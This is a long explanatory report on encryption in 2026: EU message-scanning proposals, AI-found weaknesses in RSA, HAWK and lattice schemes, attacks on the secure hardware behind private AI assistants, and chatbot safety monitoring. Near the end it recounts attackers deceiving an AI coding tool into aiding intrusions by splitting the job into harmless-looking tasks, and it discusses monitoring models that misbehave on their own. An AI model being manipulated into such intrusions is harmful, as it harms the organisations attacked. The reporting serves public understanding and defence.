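Levy and Robinson, the GCHQ officials who had defended lawful access in 2018, replied in 2022 that they saw no reason why client-side scanning couldn't be safe in many situations. Child-protection groups in several countries could jointly control the list of pictures to scan for, so that no single government could add one. Apple had planned something similar. This protects fairly well against secret additions, but a parliament that has already accepted a scanner on every phone can still vote to extend the list, and the pressure to do so after a terrorist attack would be considerable.

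A voluntary system is less alarming, since a company would have to choose to scan its own encrypted app, and Signal wouldn't. But a service may find it awkward to refuse. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reported that, under the Council's November 2025 position, authorities would sort services into three risk categories and could force high-risk ones to help develop technology to reduce the risks. An encrypted messenger popular with teenagers would be an obvious candidate for the high-risk category. If the final law, like the leaked Irish proposal, lacks an explicit exclusion, such a service could adopt client-side scanning to show that it was acting to reduce the risks.

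### Scientists, child-protection groups and governments

On the eve of the ambassadors' meeting, nearly 600 scientists working on cybersecurity and privacy urged the EU in an open letter to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Breyer (2026), a former Pirate Party MEP who has fought the regulation from the start, publicised the letter in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. Several hundred scientists had signed a similar letter in September 2025, arguing that no existing software can search the messages of hundreds of millions of people for abuse with an acceptable error rate, that small changes to a picture defeat the matching of known images, and that scanning on the device undermines the purpose of end-to-end encryption.

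The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, replied to the first of these points, but only for known images. It wrote in November 2025 that matching is effective, already in use and protective of privacy, according to the anoni.net community. The published error rate supports the IWF. Matching is easy to evade, as the scientists say, but many people evidently don't try to. In late 2020 Facebook found that copies of six videos made up more than half of the abuse material it had reported over two months.

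A coalition of children's rights advocates quoted by Eurochild, a European network of children's organisations, goes further and wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. Supporters have largely not answered the accuracy objection for new images and grooming. They can say that people will review the alerts, but in the example above that would take a thousand reviewers reading innocent messages all day.

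Generative AI makes the case for classifiers stronger than it was in 2022. The IWF found more than 3,400 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. *Policymakers can protect children without breaking the internet* (2026), from ACT, a trade association for app developers, repeats the IWF's figure of a 26,395% increase. The percentage is so high because the 2024 count was so low, but 3,400 videos in a year is still a lot. A newly generated video isn't in any database, so a law that allowed only matching, as the Parliament wants, would miss it until somebody reported it.

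The governments' arguments in the leaked cable vary in quality. Spain's representative said that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Since outsiders could find the videos, they were probably not in private messages, which supports policing TikTok's public pages instead. The Commission's representative made the better point that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching. France presented the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession for which the Parliament owed something in return. France has reason to value that concession, because WhatsApp and Messenger now encrypt most private chats and scanning reaches only the rest.

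Supporters also point to the number of cases that begin with a company's report. The EPP Group, the largest party group in the Parliament, said in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that four in five investigations start this way, and claimed that Europe was missing as many as 55,000 reports a day after the old rules expired. That would be 20 million a year, almost as many as the American clearing house received from the entire world in 2024, so the figure probably covers more than Europe. In their objections, the scientists don't dispute that voluntary reports lead to arrests. Any ban on scanning private messages would lose some of those reports.

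The other dispute is legal. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Green group, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would fail in court, which is why the Parliament insists on suspicion and a judge's approval. Stefan von Raumer, the bar association's president, argued that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. The governments have responded with softer limits. According to Alexandersson (2026), in *Chat Control 2*, some governments might accept a requirement for search plans, or a rule that companies search only parts of a service, but Ireland, which chairs the Council, insists that the law must not hinder or delay voluntary scanning.

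European courts judge such measures by whether the intrusion is proportionate to the benefit, which requires knowing how often the software is wrong. The Commission's review of voluntary scanning did not clearly establish whether the scanning was proportionate. The interim rules now require companies to publish figures on their false positives in a standard form. The first figures are due by 1 February 2027, eight weeks after negotiators hope to agree on the permanent law.

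## Weaknesses that AI has found in encryption

Britain's notice to Apple and the EU's scanning plan both bypass encryption without attacking its mathematics. In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics itself. AI companies announced three such results between July and November, and in December the American and British governments confirmed another, whose details remain secret.

The three announced results concern public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a key and check each other's signatures. Every public-key scheme depends on a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse, such as computing the powers of 5 that Alice and Bob exchanged. A fast way to reverse the calculation would affect everyone who uses the scheme, however well their software is written, whereas a bug in one company's code affects that company's customers until the company fixes it.

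| Result | Was the scheme in use? | What an attacker would need | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July 2026 | No, it was a candidate standard | For the full-size versions, far more computing power than anyone has | Nobody |
| 1,024-bit RSA, November 2026 | Yes, in outdated systems | A target that still uses keys this short | Owners and users of those systems |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, November 2026 | Yes, increasingly | A large quantum computer and an impossible amount of work on it | Nobody today |
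| Undisclosed discovery, December 2026 | Yes | Not public | Not public |

### HAWK and 1,024-bit RSA

HAWK is a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. By July 2026 it had reached the third round of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contest to choose additional signature standards. That month Anthropic announced that one of its researchers, working with the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, had found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size.

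The Hacker News (2026) reported that the discovery cut the estimated work of attacking HAWK-512 from 2^150 operations to 2^108, and of attacking HAWK-1024 from 2^288 to 2^182. The attack on HAWK-512 now takes about 4 trillion times fewer operations but is still infeasible, because a machine performing a trillion operations a second would need ten trillion years. Only the attack on HAWK-256, a much smaller version, became feasible.

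No product used HAWK, so nobody lost any protection. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Larger keys would have restored the safety margin, but much of HAWK's appeal was that its signatures were small and quick to make.

Cryptographers hold these contests to weed out weak schemes, and people had already eliminated another post-quantum candidate in 2022 without AI. The low cost of the HAWK result is more worrying. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of usage, after experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. An intelligence agency with a comparable model could afford to examine every scheme it cares about, and might keep the results secret.

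RSA is much older and much more widely used. Its security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes some trial and error. The number in a 1,024-bit key has more than 300 digits.

In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1,024-bit keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026).

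NIST told American agencies not to sign with keys this short after 2013, and browser makers stopped accepting them in website certificates soon afterwards. Some old equipment still uses them, and some mail servers still sign messages with them. These two findings pose little risk to someone using an up-to-date browser on a well-run site. The risk is greater for people whose employer or mail provider never replaced its old keys, and they usually can't tell whether it did.

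RSA keys are now usually 2,048 bits long. Breaking one with standard methods takes about 4 billion times as much work as breaking a 1,024-bit key, by NIST's ratings. AI has also helped people factor two shorter challenge numbers, RSA-260 and RSA-896, but Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* attributes this to heavy computation, not to a flaw in RSA. Privacy International published the paper on 1 December, a day before American officials disclosed that companies had found something else.

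### Anthropic's lattice papers

A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given spot, seem to be extremely hard even for a quantum computer. NIST therefore chose lattices for its main post-quantum standards, which it published in August 2024. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA is for signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps the keys short and the arithmetic fast. Cryptographers have long wondered whether the pattern might also help an attacker.

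On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results by an internal Claude model, with computer-checked proofs. One contains a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. Two weeks earlier the company had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Researchers formed the group to assess new attacks amid online rumours that AI had broken encryption, according to Otto (2026), *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.

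CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack on the NIST standards takes vastly more computation than known attacks, which were already far out of reach. The result matters because of how the work grows as lattices get larger. An attack can be a real advance in this respect and still be useless. As an invented example, suppose the old attack takes 2^n steps, where n measures the size of the lattice's repeating pattern, and the new one takes n^100. The new attack's work grows more slowly, but it takes fewer steps only once n passes about 1,000.

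- At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one 2^800, so nobody would use the new one.
- At n = 1,000, the two take about the same number of steps.
- At n = 10,000, the old attack takes 2^10,000 steps and the new one only about 2^1,329.

The new attack needs fewer operations than the older one on huge lattices, but by then both need an impractically large number. The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and add more components instead. For the smallest versions of both standards, CIRG estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, while the observable universe has roughly 2^265 atoms.

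NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, called the necessary resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". Anthropic agreed there was no practical break but said it had become somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run.

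That reservation seems fair. CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether it will ever take less work than older attacks. The group still advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far less work. It recommends using the strongest version each application can support, combined with a scheme based on different mathematics. It also wants NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, even slower ones. CIRG mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices, which run on ordinary computers and build on an OpenAI result about the difficulty of logic problems, but it doesn't estimate how much work they would take.

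Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, usually depends on structured lattices too. CIRG did not mention it in its assessment, but left open whether improved attacks could affect "other practical structured-lattice systems", which include most homomorphic schemes. Those schemes generally use a larger n than ML-KEM, so CIRG's reassurance about the NIST standards doesn't automatically cover them. This is a reason for cryptographers to publish separate estimates, but it isn't evidence that anyone can break the schemes.

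### The discovery that officials won't describe

On 2 December the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies judged that these discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

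Many readers assumed that the agencies meant the lattice papers, which had come out two days earlier. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, corrected this on 3 December, telling journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms. The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels.

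Whitehouse declined to identify the algorithms or to say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. Two days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both firms had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

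Commentators have publicly guessed which algorithm is involved, but no official has confirmed any guess. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* that no public information makes one explanation more likely than another.

For ordinary people, the most important unknown is whether the attack needs a quantum computer. If it does, nobody can use it yet. If it doesn't, who can use it depends on its cost, which officials have not published. Whitehouse expected the threat to stay "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals, and said that people generally needn't worry about their bank accounts. That is reassuring about theft, but less so for someone who mainly worries about a foreign intelligence service.

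Officials on both sides of the Atlantic advised moving to post-quantum cryptography sooner. In guidance mainly for classified and military networks, the NSA told operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, remove unapproved ones, and decide what to do about equipment that can't accept updates. It suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch (Matishak and Martin, 2026, in *Feds*). Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call to switch (Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

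The argument for secrecy is that publishing the method would help attackers before defenders had replaced the weak algorithms. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the official reassurance or deciding which systems to fix first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), who has long written about surveillance, worries that the lack of information will cause a rushed upgrade that breaks important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weakness. He offers no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. But the agency's job includes breaking other countries' encryption as well as protecting American systems, so it can have reasons to keep a weakness secret.

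That conflict of interest may soon matter more. On 6 December Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) reports that the rules could require security clearances and give the government a first look at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. Restrictions could stop a dangerous method from leaking, but they could also leave people dependent on a surveillance agency to tell them that their encryption has failed. CIRG instead wants AI companies to tell cryptographers what they tried, how hard they tried and which systems held up.

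### Recording traffic now to decrypt it later

A watcher who can't read a message today can store the ciphertext and wait. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this.

Eve would copy the numbers that Alice and Bob send each other in their key exchange, along with everything they then encrypt. Years later, with a quantum computer or a faster method, she could work out Alice's secret from those numbers, calculate the key and read the recording. Forward secrecy doesn't help here, because Eve doesn't need to get the secret from Alice's phone, which deleted it long ago.

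The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a way to check whether a switch to new encryption will come in time. If the number of years the data must stay private plus the number of years the switch will take exceeds the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption, some data will become readable too soon. For example, a clinic's records might have to stay private for 20 years, with the switch taking 4 years and the old encryption becoming breakable 15 years from now. A record sent today would be exposed for the last 5 of its 20 years, and one sent just before the switch would be exposed for the last 9.

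Nobody knows the true value of the figure set at 15 in that example. The undisclosed discovery probably makes cautious planners choose a smaller number, but without details they can't say how much smaller it should be.

AI also makes old recordings of traffic more valuable, because a model can summarise far more of them than people could read. Most people are still in less danger than this suggests, because someone must have copied their traffic at the time, and only states are known to do that on a large scale. The people most at risk are those whose old conversations could still hurt them decades later, such as a journalist's source or a dissident with relatives at home.

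Organisations can switch signature schemes somewhat later than key exchange, because an attacker has to break a signature scheme while people still rely on it. Someone who learns to forge a signature in 2035 can't use it to impersonate a website in 2026. Organisations still need to switch before attackers can forge signatures, because devices use signatures to check that software updates are genuine.

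### How far the move has got

Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of Britain's internet traffic. That is an impressive share for standards published in 2024, and it grew as HTTPS did, through new defaults. Because the figure measures traffic, it can be high while many small sites and internal company systems have yet to switch. It probably covers only key exchange; most websites' certificates still carry older signatures.

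Browsers generally use a hybrid, which runs an older key exchange alongside ML-KEM and mixes the two results into one key. An eavesdropper has to break both, so a hybrid protects against a weakness in either the older mathematics or the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM. CIRG recommends this combination.

Signal has used a hybrid of conventional and post-quantum key exchange to start conversations since 2023. In 2025 it added post-quantum protection to the ratchet that keeps changing the keys, so that a conversation can recover from a stolen key even if the thief later gets a quantum computer. Apple began moving iMessage to post-quantum encryption in 2024. WhatsApp and Messenger use Signal's protocol but don't automatically get its upgrades, because Meta writes and releases its own software. Meta's timetable matters more than Signal's because WhatsApp has far more users. Meta was not among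 the eight companies that backed the American call, but that doesn't show that it is behind.

Governments have set deadlines mainly for themselves and their suppliers.

| Who | What has to move | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Key exchange in the most important systems | 2030 |
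| US federal agencies | Signatures in the most important systems | 2031 |
| British organisations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Everything else | 2035 |

The American federal deadlines come from an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, and reporters disagree about what it requires. Otto (2026) wrote in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that it brought the final deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin reported that 2035 still applies to the whole migration, with earlier dates for the most important systems. Their account is more detailed and probably right. The dates may change soon, since Soghoian notes that NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms. Britain has kept its dates, but Whitehouse said that some organisations had treated them as more optional than the NCSC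 intended.

### Why updates matter more than any one cipher

Phone users don't choose their phone's encryption. They can't tell whether a connection uses ML-KEM, and after December's announcements even experts outside a small circle don't know which older algorithm to avoid. Users can influence whether their devices receive the replacement. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews and Erica Portnoy of the EFF sum up their advice as keeping software up to date (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026, *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*). Whitehouse likewise said that people with reputable services and automatic updates would get the improvement without doing anything.

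This works because engineers designed many systems to let them swap algorithms, a property called crypto-agility. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the algorithms it supports, and the server picks one. Adding an algorithm requires a software update at each end but not a redesign of the web.

The industry has usually had plenty of time to replace weakened cryptography. In 2005 cryptographers published a theoretical weakness in SHA-1, a function that website certificates then used. Researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced a practical attack in 2017, about when the main browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates. The industry had used nearly all of those 12 years to make the change. If AI shortens the gap to one or two years, being able to replace a cipher may matter more than a slight advantage in its strength.

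The ability to switch encryption algorithms only helps if engineers also remove the old ones, because a system that supports several algorithms can be as weak as the weakest of them. Many engineers had failed to remove export-grade encryption.

Many devices never receive updated cryptography. A cheap router or an old phone may have stopped getting updates years ago, and some equipment has its cryptography built into the hardware. The NSA warned that buying such equipment now could mean paying to replace it later. A large organisation can plan for that, but most households don't know which of their devices still get updates.

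Automatic updates also require trust in whoever sends them. A company that can strengthen encryption overnight can weaken it just as quickly, and a government that wants client-side scanning would need the same update system to install it. Refusing updates is still worse for almost everyone, because it leaves known flaws that attackers can exploit without any new mathematics. An update cannot protect traffic that someone copied earlier.

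## AI assistants that read private messages, and the secure hardware meant to protect them

An update can replace a weak cipher, but messages must still be decrypted on the recipient's phone, where an AI assistant may read them. Assistants summarise long group chats, draft replies and answer questions about old conversations. WhatsApp, Apple and Samsung have all added assistants to messaging apps that use end-to-end encryption, according to *AI Assistants* by de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues.

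The effect on privacy depends mainly on where the model runs. If it runs on the phone, the plaintext can stay there. WhatsApp's Scam Alert works this way, and Meta says no message content leaves the device for classification. But the most capable models need far more computing power than a phone has, so many features send messages to a company's server. Ordinary server software needs plaintext, so without further protection the company that runs the assistant can read a conversation that the messaging service couldn't.

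### One person's assistant, everyone's messages

Even if you keep AI off your own phone, the people you write to may use assistants that read your messages. Nabil Benamar, a professor in Morocco, points out in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* that a sender can't tell whether this is happening.

Group chats are the most exposed. For example, if one person in ten uses an assistant that can read their chats, and people decide independently, the chance that at least one other person in the chat uses one is 10% in a one-to-one chat and 1 − 0.9^19, or about 86%, in a group with 19 other members.

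Recipients could always forward or screenshot a message, but they had to choose which one. An assistant with access to the app can process every message, and the user may not have asked it to. In July 2025 Google gave its Gemini assistant access to WhatsApp on Android phones by default, and many users found out only through an email. Microsoft's Recall, a feature of some Windows computers, regularly saves pictures of the screen, including any open chat. Signal responded in May 2025 by blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, using a function that Microsoft built to stop people from copying films.

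That workaround shows how little an app can do when the assistant is part of the operating system, which controls what every app may hide. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, warned in October 2026 of "the elimination of the possibility to provide privacy as an independent application developer". She wants operating system makers to provide settings that control whether AI can read an app's data. The EFF wants system-level AI to have no access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in.

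An opt-in would have prevented the Gemini surprise, but only the phone's owner gets to choose, not the other 19 people in the group. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting comes closer to giving them a say. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) says people can use it to keep their most sensitive chats out of features such as mentioning Meta AI. The setting can't control every assistant that another company has built into a member's phone.

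### How a phone checks a server

For assistants that run on servers, the industry relies on trusted hardware to protect private messages. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this hardware separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. A cloud company or Meta operates the server, while the processor's maker is responsible for keeping the operator away from the protected data.

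Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes one such system in detail. When someone asks for a summary of unread messages, the system works roughly like this.

1. The server's processor, made by AMD, runs the AI service in an isolated area. The server's own operating system and administrators should not be able to look inside.
2. The processor encrypts whatever that area writes to the server's main memory, with a key that the rest of the machine never receives. Somebody who reads the memory chips should find only ciphertext.
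3. While the area starts up, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software in it.
4. The phone sends a fresh random number. The isolated area creates a new key pair, and the processor signs a report that ties together the fingerprint, the random number and the public key. It signs with a secret key specific to that chip, and AMD's certificates vouch for it.
5. The phone checks the signature and looks for proof that the software's fingerprint is in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare. If a check fails, the phone sends nothing.
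6. The phone encrypts the messages so that only the isolated area can read them. The model writes the summary, the area returns it encrypted, and the service keeps no copy.

Steps 3 to 5, called remote attestation, provide evidence of what software a machine is running, whereas a website's certificate proves who controls a domain. Attestation doesn't show that the software is harmless, so somebody has to inspect it. Meta gives the program files to "eligible researchers" but keeps the AI models and their standing instructions private.

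The public log makes secret changes harder. If a government ordered Meta to install software that copied messages, phones would not connect until that version appeared in the log, where researchers could ask what had changed. Meta also sends requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address and makes it difficult to steer one person's messages to a server that somebody has tampered with.

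Everything depends on the chip's signing key. Anyone who steals it could sign a false report for a machine with no protection at all.

### Four services

Apple started the trend in 2024 with a service for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that nobody but the user, not even Apple, can access the data. At first the service ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that it would also run on Intel and Nvidia hardware in Google's data centres. Apple keeps control of the software there and says it will publish all of the program files. It keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the service. For the parts that could leak data, it requires attestation from at least two independent suppliers, so a thief with one supplier's key would still fail the check. Apple was phasing in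 these protections during a summer preview.

WhatsApp's version covers message summaries and writing suggestions. In May 2026 Meta added a private, text-only chatbot mode, and it has announced a Side Chat for consulting Meta AI privately about a conversation in progress, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). Meta acknowledges two gaps. The memory on the Nvidia graphics processors isn't encrypted, though Nvidia's packaging makes it hard to tap. And when the chatbot needs current information, it sends search queries in plaintext to Meta, which passes them to a search engine. A prompt can produce up to five queries of up to 100 characters each. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, and users can turn searching off, but a query can be long enough to include a friend's name and diagnosis.

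Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which uses AMD's trusted hardware alongside Google's own AI chips. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes two uses on Pixel phones, suggestions from a feature called Magic Cue and summaries of voice recordings. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the system, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). They found that a flaw in the relay that hides users' addresses could unmask people under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because the traffic of so many users creates a lot of noise, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). The review excluded the phone apps and the platform built on AMD's trusted hardware, the layer that academic researchers have attacked most.

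The fourth service, Confer, is a chatbot run by Moxie Marlinspike, who co-developed the Signal protocol. Marlinspike says only users can read their chats. Confer also relies on trusted hardware and attestation. Marlinspike is also helping Meta protect its chatbot, according to the title of a Privacy Guides forum discussion, *Signal’s Creator Is Helping Encrypt Meta AI*.

| Service | Who gets it | Whose hardware | What outsiders can check |
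|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users of Apple Intelligence | Apple; also Intel, Nvidia and Google | The program files, and live servers in a research mode |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | WhatsApp users who choose an AI feature | AMD and Nvidia | The program files, for eligible researchers, and a public log |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Users of some Pixel features | AMD and Google | NCC Group's published review |
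| Confer | People who sign up for it | Hardware from outside chip makers | Attestation and published server code |

### What researchers have broken

Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least six attacks on the secure hardware behind AI assistants that read private messages. The researchers used test machines and did not attack any live service.

| Attack | What it showed | Access needed | Equipment |
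|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Protected data taken from Intel and AMD servers with older memory | Physical access and control of the server's software | Under €50 |
| WireTap, October 2025 | An attestation key taken from an Intel server with older memory | Physical access and control of the server's software | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Keys, including attestation keys, taken from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
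| DDRop, September 2026 | Protected memory read and attestation forged on Intel servers; AMD's protection also affected | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | $159 in parts |
| Mior, November 2026 | Protected memory read and changed, and attestation forged, on an AMD server | Control of the server's software, including its start-up firmware | A graphics card or similar device |
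| Skyfall, November 2026 | A disk-encryption key recovered from a protected area on an AMD server | Control of the software that manages the protected areas | None |

TEE.fail weakened confidence in attestation the most, because it took keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. With those keys the researchers could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that active tampering is feasible on newer designs too, using a small circuit board that someone can install in minutes. Intel offers an optional, stricter mode that prevents DDRop from reading other customers' data, but an attacker can still forge an attestation for their own machine.

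AMD and Intel gave much the same answer to the three attacks of 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announced no fix for Battering RAM because AMD does not promise that the product will withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks are out of scope. This position makes some sense for a hospital that rents servers in a guarded building and mainly fears attacks over the network.

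It is much less satisfying for a WhatsApp user, because Meta has promised to protect users from Meta itself, and the company owns the servers and employs the people who guard them. De Meulemeester and colleagues list who could get the necessary access: rogue technicians, anyone who handles the machine before delivery, and governments that compel access. Britain's order to Apple shows that government compulsion is plausible. A circuit board placed inside a server would not appear in a software log.

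DDRop costs $159, far less than the roughly $470,000 per phone that NSO charged for its spyware, but its user must get into a data centre and already control the server. Each server handles requests from many users, so tampering with one would expose many people at once. The attacker would see only the messages that reached the server during the attack, because the service keeps no history, and the relay would prevent them from choosing whose messages arrived.

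Mior and Skyfall don't require anyone to open a machine, so the exclusion for physical attacks doesn't cover them, and AMD is fixing both. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD's fixes are dated 12 August and that the company planned to give server makers firmware updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, though the researchers tested only one processor model. WhatsApp can refuse to connect to a server that lacks these fixes, but a phone has no similar way to detect an extra circuit board in the server.

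Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could also silently divert a phone's connection to a compromised machine after the phone had verified a legitimate one (SC Media, *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. SC Media names WhatsApp's Private Processing among the affected systems.

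### Good enough for what?

The best evidence for trusted hardware comes from Trail of Bits' security audit of WhatsApp's system before launch, which found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Some would have let a malicious insider at Meta run unapproved software while the attestation still looked valid. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones with an explanation for each. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that trusted hardware can make private AI features possible, but only "with rigorous attention to implementation details". The firm found no fundamental flaw in the approach and expects other companies to repeat the same mistakes. The audit dealt mainly with software, and it noted that AMD's design doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks.

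Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, calls Meta's private mode a new bar for confidential AI. His reasons include that courts can force companies to keep and hand over chat records, as happened to OpenAI in its dispute with *The New York Times*, and that some people never ask about a worrying symptom because they don't feel safe doing so. He would like the law to protect conversations with AI as it does those with a doctor or lawyer, but thinks such a privilege needs a technical guarantee behind it.

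The EFF reached the opposite verdict in September 2026 in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026). TEEs are trusted execution environments, the technical name for trusted hardware. Portnoy and Klosowski contrast the mathematical guarantees of end-to-end encryption with AI features that blur the line around a private conversation, though they consider features that run on the phone less concerning. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, is blunter in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*. He writes that confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta, and that anyone who wants AI in their chats should run it on their own equipment.

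The two sides mostly compare the hardware with different things. Barczentewicz compares it with an ordinary chatbot, whose owner can read and store everything. The hardware is a large improvement on that, even if a determined insider might break into it with a circuit board, and people with a medical question are better off using it. Gillmor and the EFF compare it with an encrypted chat that no company could read. Sending those messages to a server replaces a guarantee based on mathematics with one based on chip design and physical security. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data using mathematics alone, but the method is still far too slow for a large language model.

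The EFF seems right about private conversations between people, particularly because whoever asks for a summary decides for everyone else in the chat. The past year's attacks strengthen its case. If phones become powerful enough to summarise long chats on their own, most of this dispute will disappear.

### Watching the people who use chatbots

Most conversations with AI have no such protection. Marlinspike argues that they feel like talking to a friend but are really "a huge group chat", since the company stores them for training and analysis. He is more critical of safety monitoring, in which AI companies score users' activity for signs of misuse and send the worst cases to human reviewers. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the result "larger and more efficient than any other mass surveillance machinery in history".

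The companies give serious reasons for monitoring conversations. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations in which users plan to harm others to a small team, which can ban the account and, if someone is in imminent danger, tell the police. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic noticed the campaign by monitoring how accounts used the tool, and the attacks might otherwise have continued for much longer.

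Marlinspike would watch the models instead. Companies would train small models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check the general models. That would help against a model that misbehaves on its own, but it seems weaker against people who deceive a well-behaved model, as in the campaign Anthropic reported. The attackers claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and split the job into small tasks that looked harmless. Their intent was visible mainly in the pattern of use, which a company can see only by looking at what its users do.

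Chatbot companies hold what people ask in private, in plaintext, and their software reads all of it. No wiretapping agency ever had access on that scale. As with message scanning, most of the conversations that reach a reviewer probably belong to innocent people. A government could also ask the companies for the scores their software gives conversations, or have it score them for other things.

Meta's system for WhatsApp is one possible compromise. Its safety classifiers can run inside the isolated area, and Meta designed the system so that the company can't see their results. The assistant can refuse a dangerous request without anyone learning who made it, but Meta can't use those refusals to recognise someone who keeps trying or a group of accounts working together.

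## Homomorphic encryption: computing on data that stays encrypted

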